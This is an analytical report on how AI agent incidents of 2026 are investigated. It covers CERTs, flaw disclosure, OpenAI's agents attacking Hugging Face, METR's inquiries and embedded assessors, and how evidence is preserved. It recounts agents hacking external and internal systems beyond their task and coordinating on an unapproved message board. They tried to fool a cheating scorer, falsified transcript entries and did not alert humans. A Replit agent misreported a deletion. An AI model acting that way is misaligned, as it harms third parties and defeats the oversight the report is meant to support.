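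The AI-ISAC seems to have made little visible progress by the middle of 2026. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), submitted to Congress in June, lists the existing channels for sharing information and does not include it. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and he urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. The Forum has its own channel, through which members privately share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. Using channels that people already trust is quicker, but the Forum's members share only with one another, so their channel does not help an outside investigator.

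European and Asian governments have mostly extended the work of existing bodies. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, each member state names one of its response teams to coordinate the disclosure of flaws, which can include flaws in AI software. Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute, has written a guide to preparing for AI incidents. The guide compares conventional response frameworks with what AI requires. It also has a section on observability and controllability, which roughly mean being able to see what a system is doing and to stop it.

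### CERTs and the agent incidents of 2026

National teams and information-sharing centres told the organisations they serve about the Hugging Face break-in, but the public accounts do not describe any CERT examining the evidence. Thailand's national team, ThaiCERT, summarised Hugging Face's disclosures in a bulletin on 21 July, *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). Three days later, OT-ISAC, a sharing centre for operators of industrial equipment, issued *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) and told members that it had confirmed no direct relevance to their control systems. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, advised organisations to replace passwords and access keys regularly and to divide up their networks so that a stolen key gives access to less. It referred to the companies' own accounts for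 the facts of the incident.

These bulletins were useful to people deciding what to do that week, but they aren't independent confirmation. An investigator who counted them as extra sources would be counting Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts several times.

Others did the investigating. According to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*, Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists and used AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed what its agent had done only after someone had notified the FBI. A CERT may have helped confidentially. This is most likely in the Australian case, since a national team would normally protect government websites.

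One of a CERT's strengths is hearing from several victims, and the agents had used accounts or systems at other companies besides Hugging Face. But comparing OpenAI's and Hugging Face's reports could have helped a CERT find the culprit at most a day sooner, because OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face within a day of noticing suspicious activity in its own network. A CERT might have helped more by asking AI companies on 16 July to check whether the intruder was theirs, if they had been willing to look.

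A CERT would have had more time with the German wiki, because its moderator noticed the agents' pages three months before the public learned of them. The CERT could have passed a complaint to Microsoft, which knows who was using its cloud service to post on some of the affected sites. But the moderator would probably have taken the posts for spam, and a busy team would probably have agreed. The agents also left material on sites in several countries, each perhaps covered by a different team, so no single team was likely to see the pattern.

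### When the fault is in the model's behaviour

CERT/CC tried its procedure on model behaviour in 2025, when two researchers reported jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Nearly the same wording worked on services from several companies, so this looked like a good case for a coordinator. CERT/CC notified most of the companies on 6 March and published on 25 April.

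Six of the seven companies listed in CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) had sent no statement: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X. DeepSeek replied but disputed that this was the kind of flaw CERT/CC handles, calling it "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a weakness in the system's architecture. The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one of the two jailbreaks. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had changed their services to stop the jailbreaks, but it didn't name them or give the problem a CVE number, so a reader cannot tell which services were fixed.

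At least somebody could rerun those jailbreaks to see whether they still worked. Harmful behaviour that a model has learned in training can be harder to pin down. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board to coordinate with one another before the break-in. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, reports that OpenAI is building new training environments to teach models to distrust instructions from other agents that arrive outside approved channels. An advisory about that behaviour would look very different from the one about Transformers:

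| Part of the advisory | Flaw in Transformers | Agents acting on one another's unapproved messages |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model; perhaps others |
| Fault | The library saved a file before asking permission | Could lie in the training, the test's design or the supervision |
| Fix | Version 5.17.0 | More training, with uncertain results |
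| Who can check the fix | Anyone who reads the code | Mainly OpenAI |
| What users can do | Install the update | Very little |

Unlike a patch, retraining doesn't change a line of code that someone can identify. A retrained model may stop following messages on a message board like the original one but still follow them when they arrive another way. Testers can run the model many times to see whether the behaviour has become rarer, but they need access to it.

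People also need to agree that something is a fault before they can disclose it. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes "flaw" as a wider term than "vulnerability", defines it as "any unexpected model behavior" outside the intent and scope of the model's design, and suggests an adjudication process to decide which reports are valid. This definition would cover the agents' posts on the German wiki, though a developer could dispute whether they were "unexpected". OpenAI had seen the posts as more of what its research already described, so it could have said that it expected them. An adjudicator would have to decide whether a known problem still counts as a flaw when it appears on someone else's website.

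### The proposal for coordinated disclosure of AI flaws

In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and more than thirty co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the best-known plan for adapting coordinated disclosure to general-purpose AI. The group included McIlvenny of the SEI and people from HackerOne, a company that runs disclosure programmes for others. They wanted three changes:

- Outsiders who find flaws should file standard reports and follow good-faith rules, such as not harming real users and giving the developer a chance to act before they publish.
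- Developers should run disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.
- A new Disclosure Coordination Center should send each report to everyone whose products may have the flaw.

The legal promise matters because a developer's terms of service may forbid the testing that finds flaws. Bugcrowd, another company that runs disclosure programmes, welcomed both the promise and the coordination centre. Both companies could gain business from such a system, but it would address a real gap. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) looked at 264 companies and found that 36% had no disclosure policy. The problems most often excluded from the other companies' policies were jailbreaks and false statements by models.

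A working version, FLARE-AI, appeared in July 2026. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) introduced it as a free system developed with 49 experts from 32 organisations. Anyone can fill in one form about a flaw or an incident and choose who receives it, such as the developer, a government agency, an incident database or CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff and AISIRT review the reports that arrive through VINCE and arrange disclosure where they think it is warranted. At launch, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

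*Position* (2024) argues that applying existing methods to AI security is "doomed to fail", partly because a company's models and data need protection, it is hard to get anyone to take ownership of a flaw, and it is unclear what information would let others learn from a report. It recommends that an independent third party handle reports. Longpre and colleagues propose something similar, so the two sides mostly agree that a coordinator is needed and disagree more about how much it can borrow from CERTs. The Transformers case supports borrowing CERT methods for software flaws, but the silence of six companies in the jailbreak case supports the objection for flaws in model behaviour.

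A coordinator may also have too little leverage. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes this from experience as the head of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many leading developers. The developers listen to FAR.AI's findings, but they dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act on any particular finding. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports of jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction, but researchers must sign a confidentiality agreement and may not publish without permission.

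With ordinary software, the threat of publication overcomes some of this. The threat is riskier with a jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix, because publishing the details could give anyone a working method. A coordinator could describe the problem without the method, but outsiders would then find the claim harder to check.

FLARE-AI accepts reports of incidents as well as flaws, so a wiki moderator could now use it to report strange posts. The moderator would still have to choose a developer by guessing whose agents wrote the posts. Even if the report reached the right company, that company would decide whether to show the agents' transcripts to anyone outside.

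## Investigations by outsiders whom the developer invites in

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI showed its agents' transcripts to outsiders. On 29 July 2026, eight days after disclosing its part in the break-in, the company reached an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood started work on OpenAI's premises that evening. They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

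### Three visits to OpenAI

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts that it had selected and part of a message board that the agents had set up without permission inside OpenAI's systems. Wijk and colleagues asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a full copy of the board. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they had had so little time with the larger set and did not know how complete it was.

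OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August, and this time they tested the transcripts for gaps. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

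For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI gave the investigators 1,196 more transcripts, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the board. This brought the total to about 1,300, all of which included the agents' raw reasoning. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators matched 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely writer. Without these tests, they might have published an account of the attack based on transcripts that the company had picked and that covered less than a third of the activity.

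The investigators had asked for a broader set of data on 3 August but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted because assembling the data would have taken much longer. It provided the larger set after reading in a second draft that the investigators might have missed important events. The prospect of that statement being published probably gave them some leverage, although they credit OpenAI with being willing to share.

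### What the agents had done

About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the test would detect cheating, rather than to steal its answers. An estimated 30–40% of the programs in the test were impossible to break into in the way the instructions required. Within hours, agents with these tasks had found a general way to produce the right answers anyway. But they had read the research paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool this scorer. OpenAI had never included such a scorer in its version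 of the test, so the agents could have received full marks by handing in their answers on the first evening.

Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. There were a few signs of restraint. For example, the agent that had found working Hugging Face credentials vetoed another agent's plan to email a real person because it considered this social engineering.

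The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 700 agents had carried out the attack "instead of one or two". The comparison probably confuses agents with models, because OpenAI had named two models in July and a company can run thousands of agents on one model. OpenAI had also revealed the message board on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. The outsiders added the scale, the motive and a detailed history of how the agents had organised themselves. The motive matters for prevention, because a company that believed its agents were after the answers would guard the answers more closely. That would have done little to prevent this attack, and removing the impossible tasks might have done more.

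The two reports of 26 August do not fully confirm each other. OpenAI used the outsiders' work in its analysis, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The outsiders did not see that report before publication, and their job did not include checking its claims.

### The permitted questions and dates

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions:

1. Which models were involved, and were they meant for release?
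2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The other six resemble questions in METR's earlier proposal for such inquiries, but the agreement left out three of the proposal's subjects: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

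So the outsiders could ask a lot about the agents but very little about OpenAI. Readers have only the company's account of why the safeguards failed, although it brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

Accounts differ on the period covered. Fortune gives it as 7 to 13 July, as do Wijk and colleagues in a short summary of their findings. In their full report, they write that OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but that almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The one earlier transcript, which they had to request, came from an agent that gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI server on 26 June. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because of that incident and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day.

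Even the longer period left out much of what the agents did. They had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The excluded question about a broader pattern would also have covered the German wiki, which became public nine days after the report appeared.

The investigators also could not run the research model. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done but could not test whether it would do the same in different circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks outside experts should be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data.

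### Redaction and independence

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The investigators' private draft quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. According to a statement on the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. In response to other comments from OpenAI, the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

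There is a good case that this investigation was not independent. OpenAI set the dates, chose the first transcripts and made the final decision on what non-public material appeared. It supplied about $400,000 worth of free computing, including the use of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the transcripts. It also got good publicity from the word "independent". If it disliked the result, it could decline to invite these investigators, or anyone, next time.

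Wijk and colleagues concede in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They say these considerations affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They add that OpenAI was very forthcoming, and they think the exercise set a strong precedent.

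The footnote is unusually candid, but readers still can't tell which passages the investigators softened. Diplomacy is more likely to have affected the tone than the counts of agents and messages, which don't make OpenAI look good. The investigators could also speak more bluntly elsewhere, and one of them described the incident as "a major warning shot" in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The report is good evidence about what the agents did that week, but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI behaved responsibly, because the investigators had agreed not to examine that question.

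### METR's inquiry into Claude's incidents

In September, Anthropic agreed to a METR inquiry with looser limits. It concerns four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic says that METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that employees may share confidential information with it. The inquiry will initially run for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but both sides must agree to any extension.

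Anthropic had already found new evidence while preparing for the inquiry. In July, it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, its staff came across transcripts that the search had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The first search had covered only places where staff believed a model might have had internet access, so it could miss an incident if they were wrong about that.

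Anthropic has also revised its explanation of the first three incidents. On 30 July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often described the internet as a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and their reasoning biased, discounting considerable evidence that the systems were real. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

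Anthropic's own staff made this change, which shows that a company can reach an unflattering conclusion without outsiders. METR can test whether the new explanation is better than the old one. Others can test part of it too, because Anthropic published the transcript of the incident it found most worrying. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let the outsiders publish only extracts.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

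Both inquiries began after something had gone wrong. An embedded assessor, who has continuing access inside a developer close to an employee's, can be in place before an incident. In September, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access".

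Six METR staff now work with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that it cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

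Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and publish "reasoned conclusions" about it. Readers must then trust METR on points they cannot check, so METR's independence matters more. Anthropic lists independence among its requirements and says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

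OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. One is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Transluce; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

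NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says these agreements appear much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz approves of the four choices but reaches the same conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which he finds plausible, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

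Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees that the access falls short. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's. Under the terms it lists, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models for six weeks from early December, read their raw reasoning, and review selected internal tests and many transcripts from past runs. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on any request for more access. It pays Transluce no fee but covers computing costs. Transluce controls its report, subject to redactions, and the complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

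In a longer pilot, six Apollo Research staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' training or oversight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

The arrangements give the companies different amounts of control over what the public reads:

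| Arrangement (2026) | What the company can do | What the outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Describe the scope and terms, and state whether OpenAI removed anything important |
| METR staff at Anthropic, from October | Require some redactions, but not veto the report | Publish the results of their risk assessments |
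| OpenAI's four assessors, from November | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay | Publish independently within an agreed scope |
| Transluce's contract within that group | Also bar publication of results about internal-only models | Say whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and give the full report to the board committee |

Even without a veto, a company has a lot of control over a report if it has a broad right to redact. Almost everything of interest in a transcript is non-public, so a company that can remove all non-public information could reduce a report to very little. OpenAI did not do this in August, but the agreement would have allowed it. A company has much less control if it can remove only a few defined kinds of information.

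Transluce's restriction on internal-only models would have been a serious obstacle to public reporting in July, because the model behind about 95% of the attack on Hugging Face was internal-only. Wijk and colleagues could write about it at length, but under Transluce's contract, an assessor who uncovered the same behaviour could have told the board committee but not the public.

### What changes when someone is already inside

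Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt arrived 16 days after the last attack on Hugging Face. By then, OpenAI had locked away the main model, and a server rebuild had wiped the agents' earlier messages. The investigators spent much of their effort during the first two visits working out what data existed and how staff had selected it. An assessor who already knew the company's systems could skip some of this work and ask staff to preserve evidence before repairs began.

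Assessors who are present during development can also find problems earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An assessor reading transcripts in June might have noticed agents posting on the German wiki and asked whether anyone had told its owner.

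That would depend on which transcripts the assessor could read. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, which is different from watching live security experiments. Apollo Research's remit is closer to that, since it covers training and internal use. The assessor would also have to recognise what they were looking at. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, made a similar point about the METR team at Anthropic, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An assessor cannot repeat a test on a model that the company has made inaccessible.

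OpenAI's pilots are also short. Transluce's pilot ends in January 2027, and Apollo Research's ends a couple of months later. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. If agents cause another incident in a gap between agreements, outsiders will have to negotiate access again while the company is handling the emergency.

Companies also choose which incidents outsiders can investigate. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, such as escaping from a test or inventing results. The inquiries at OpenAI and Anthropic cover five incidents in total. The companies had already disclosed most of those five, so inviting METR in was less risky than it would be for a company whose incident was still secret.

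Assessors whom a developer has let in still need permission for each new set of records. If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and to the board committee. If they also refuse, Transluce can tell readers what it asked for and did not get.

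## Where the evidence lies and how it is preserved

Several organisations usually each hold part of the evidence about an AI incident. After the attack on Hugging Face, there were traces on public websites, logs at Hugging Face, records at companies whose services the agents had used, and transcripts at OpenAI. OpenAI also had the models and their training data, and it employed the people who had run the test. Investigators can learn things from each kind of evidence that they can't learn from the others, and some kinds last much longer than others.

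### The layers of evidence

Public traces, such as edits to a wiki or files on a sharing site, show what an agent posted and often when, but rarely who was running it. The site's owner decides how long these traces stay online. DseWiki's moderator began deleting the agents' pages after nine days, while the links containing programs used against Hugging Face were still online more than two months after the attack.

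The victim's logs record what happened on its machines, such as logins, commands and copied files. They are the best evidence of damage, but they record the agent's actions only from when it arrives, so they don't show what task it was given or by whom. Victims choose how long to keep their logs, and the owner of a hobby site may keep almost none.

An agent usually reaches its victim through intermediaries, such as cloud hosts, storage services and link shorteners. Their records can connect an action to a customer's account, which public traces often cannot. Some of these records are short-lived. Amazon's cloud service, for example, gives customers a searchable history of the last 90 days of account activity, unless they arrange to store it for longer. Hugging Face described the July attack as coming from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", which are temporary, isolated computers that may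 leave nothing behind when they shut down.

Only the developer's transcripts show an agent's reasoning alongside its actions, although a business that runs an agent on its own systems may have a copy. Customers' transcripts can be deleted quickly. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Developers may keep transcripts of their own tests for longer. In August 2026, Anthropic was still able to find one from January.

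The developer also holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The weights can last indefinitely if somebody keeps a copy. Investigators with access to them can run the model again and see whether it repeats the behaviour. Access to the training data lets investigators look for what led the model to behave that way. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data with AI tools to find how often similar incidents occurred during training.

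Staff can explain decisions that no agent's transcript covers. On 27 June, for instance, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. An investigator would have to ask them why, preferably before they forgot the details or left the company.

The table shows how each kind of investigator can get this evidence.

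| Evidence | Volunteer collective | CERT | Invited investigator | Statutory investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public traces | By right | By right | By right | By right |
| Victim's logs | By consent | By consent | By consent of the victim | By right |
| Intermediaries' records | By consent | By consent | By consent of the intermediary | By right |
| Transcripts and reasoning | Not at all, unless published | By consent | By consent | By right |
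| Weights and training data | Not at all, unless published | By consent, in principle | By consent | By right |
| Staff testimony | By consent | By consent | By consent | By right |

The last column applies only if a law gives the investigator power over whoever holds the evidence, which may not be the case for a company abroad. A company that invites an investigator can give access only to evidence it controls. OpenAI could let METR read its transcripts, but it couldn't give METR access to Hugging Face's logs.

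### How much Hugging Face worked out for itself

Hugging Face's investigation is a good test of what a victim can establish without the developer's help. Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events by 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. On 27 July it published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which covers about 17,600 actions.

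*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes Hugging Face's summary of how it investigated the attack. The agents had used another company's cloud service as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from there while stopping the intrusion. Its investigators matched the commands in those logs with records from Hugging Face's own machines, then grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. The agents had encrypted many of the programs they sent, but the investigators deciphered most of them with the help of GLM-5.2, a Chinese AI model.

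Hugging Face first tried commercial models from leading developers, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from going to another company. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read OpenAI's transcripts, but OpenAI switched the filters off for them. Volunteers who can't get filters switched off may need an open-weight model too.

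Hugging Face used this evidence to time the first recorded action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and to trace the agents from their outside base into its own systems. It also concluded that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test.

Hugging Face had not identified the model before OpenAI came forward. In its account of 27 July, it inferred that the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions, but they were mainly looking for clues about how the test would detect cheating. Its summary also refers to "the agent", although about 700 took part. Anyone who saw only the commands could easily make either mistake.

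Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's later account. But the number of recorded events had hardly changed since 16 July, so OpenAI probably added more background than raw evidence. Hugging Face was lucky to get the logs from the agents' outside base. With only its own records, it would have seen much less of how the agents prepared the attack.

### How evidence disappears

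People often delete evidence before they know it is evidence. Wiki moderators routinely clear strange pages, which may survive only if the software keeps old versions. Companies also delete old logs automatically to save space or protect privacy.

The EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, warn that this may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually and nobody notices for months. Anthropic's January incident supports their concern, although it was an accident rather than an attack. A company that deleted its transcripts after six months would have had none from January to find in August. Amendments have postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including this one, until December 2027 at the earliest.

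Stopping a harmful agent can also destroy evidence, because the agent's context, the text the model has in front of it at a given moment, may exist only while the agent is running. AI Investigations, a website whose maintainer goes by the name ESI, has a guide to the first four hours after an incident. It recommends taking away the agent's credentials first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and shutting it down only as a last resort. The guide also advises against immediately asking the agent why it did what it did, because the question would add new text to the session that investigators want to preserve, and the answer might be false. In July 2025, for example, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database and wrongly claimed that it could not be restored.

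Leaving an agent running also has risks. When a session grows too long, the software may replace the older part with a summary, so the original text can be lost while responders decide what to do. The agent may also do more damage. On 20 July, OpenAI was dealing with agents that had gained administrator access inside its own network. It shut down programs they had started and wiped the machines it knew they had compromised. It's hard to blame the company for acting quickly. It also tried to limit the loss of evidence by preserving files that agents had stored on an outside service before removing them from public view.

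Wijk and colleagues found that most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' temporary environments had been reset.

OpenAI locked away its research model just after the model had attacked another company. This was a sensible precaution, and unlike deletion, it preserved the weights. But the weights are of little use as evidence if nobody may examine them, and outsiders cannot check that OpenAI still has them. A developer could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on secure conditions in which investigators may run such a model.

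Agents can also falsify parts of their own record. Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained false entries. Investigators therefore need to check transcripts against logs that the agent could not change. For example, if a transcript contains a command to copy a file from Hugging Face, Hugging Face's logs should show a download of that file at about the same time.

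That check depends on accurate times, but OpenAI's transcripts gave only an approximate start and end for each agent's run, with no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct those times. Wijk and colleagues estimated them instead, and tested their method on 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact time.

### Saving evidence so that others can trust it

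An investigator who finds a public trace should save a copy before telling anyone who might delete it. A screenshot is quick to take but easy to fake. A better copy includes the page's underlying code, its address and the time of collection. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, will save many public pages on request through its Wayback Machine. Its copies are more convincing than an investigator's own because the library has no stake in the dispute.

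Investigators can then use a cryptographic hash to show that nobody has altered the copy. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, a file containing only the word "hello" gives 64 characters that begin with 2cf24dba. Changing the word to "Hello" gives a string that begins with 185f8db3.

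Suppose a volunteer saves a wiki page on 4 September and publishes its hash the same day. A month later, anyone with the file can calculate the hash again. If it matches the published hash, the file is the one the volunteer had on 4 September. The match does not prove that an AI agent wrote the page, or that the volunteer didn't alter it before calculating the hash. Publishing the hash promptly matters because someone who keeps both the file and the hash private could change them together.

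Redaction complicates this, because removing a single password changes the hash. For example, nobody can directly compare the redacted data that Swarm traces released with the original links. One solution is to publish hashes of both versions and let a trusted third party inspect the original. Hugging Face did something similar for Swarm traces when it confirmed that the programs matched its own evidence.

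A chain of custody is a list of everyone who held a file, with the dates and what they did to it. Under the International Criminal Court's technical protocol, the list should be in chronological order and identify the source, the original author and the recipient, according to The Engine Room's *RESOURCES FOR HUMAN RIGHTS DOCUMENTERS*. A volunteer can easily keep such a list in a spreadsheet, but it is harder for an invited investigator to keep a complete one because the evidence has already spent weeks inside the company. OpenAI assured Wijk and colleagues that nobody had redacted their transcripts, and they saw no sign of redaction, but they still had to rely on OpenAI's word for what had happened to the files before they arrived.

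The best-known standard for this kind of work comes from human rights investigations. The UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022) for people who use online material to investigate war crimes and other violations of international law. Courts had been receiving more of this material but had no shared method for judging it. The protocol warns that a court cannot treat information as reliable if investigators collected and preserved it using unsound methods.

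An online guide to the standard, *Berkeley Protocol* (2025), lists its six phases. They would work for the German wiki as follows:

1. **Online inquiry:** search for sites where agents may have posted.
2. **Preliminary assessment:** decide whether a page is relevant and whether it is safe and lawful to collect.
3. **Collection:** save the page with its address and time.
4. **Preservation:** calculate the hash, store copies in separate places and start the chain of custody.
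5. **Verification:** check the page against other evidence, such as the site's own edit history.
6. **Investigative analysis:** work out what the verified pages show when put together.

Investigators racing to find new sites can easily skip the second phase, but that is when they should notice that a page contains someone's password. Following the protocol would also help if a case reached court. The protocol applies to material that investigators can find openly, so it cannot make up for missing transcripts.

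### What developers should keep about their agents

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers, and companies that put agents into use, keep three kinds of information and give it to investigators on request:

- **Activity logs:** complete inputs and outputs for the model and for the software around it, including the model's reasoning. Each entry should have a time, the version of the model or component, and anonymous identifiers for the user and session.
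- **System documentation:** how the developer trained and tested the model, with a record of what changed in each new version.
- **Tool records:** what the agent tried to do with each tool, what it got back, how it gained access and what errors occurred.

They recommend keeping logs for a default period rather than a fixed one. The company would extend it if an incident needs more investigation, and would keep logs longer for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money. They also want investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the same version of the model in the same conditions. OpenAI met much of the first recommendation because it had kept detailed reasoning from most of the relevant agents, but it fell short on times and on access to the main model.

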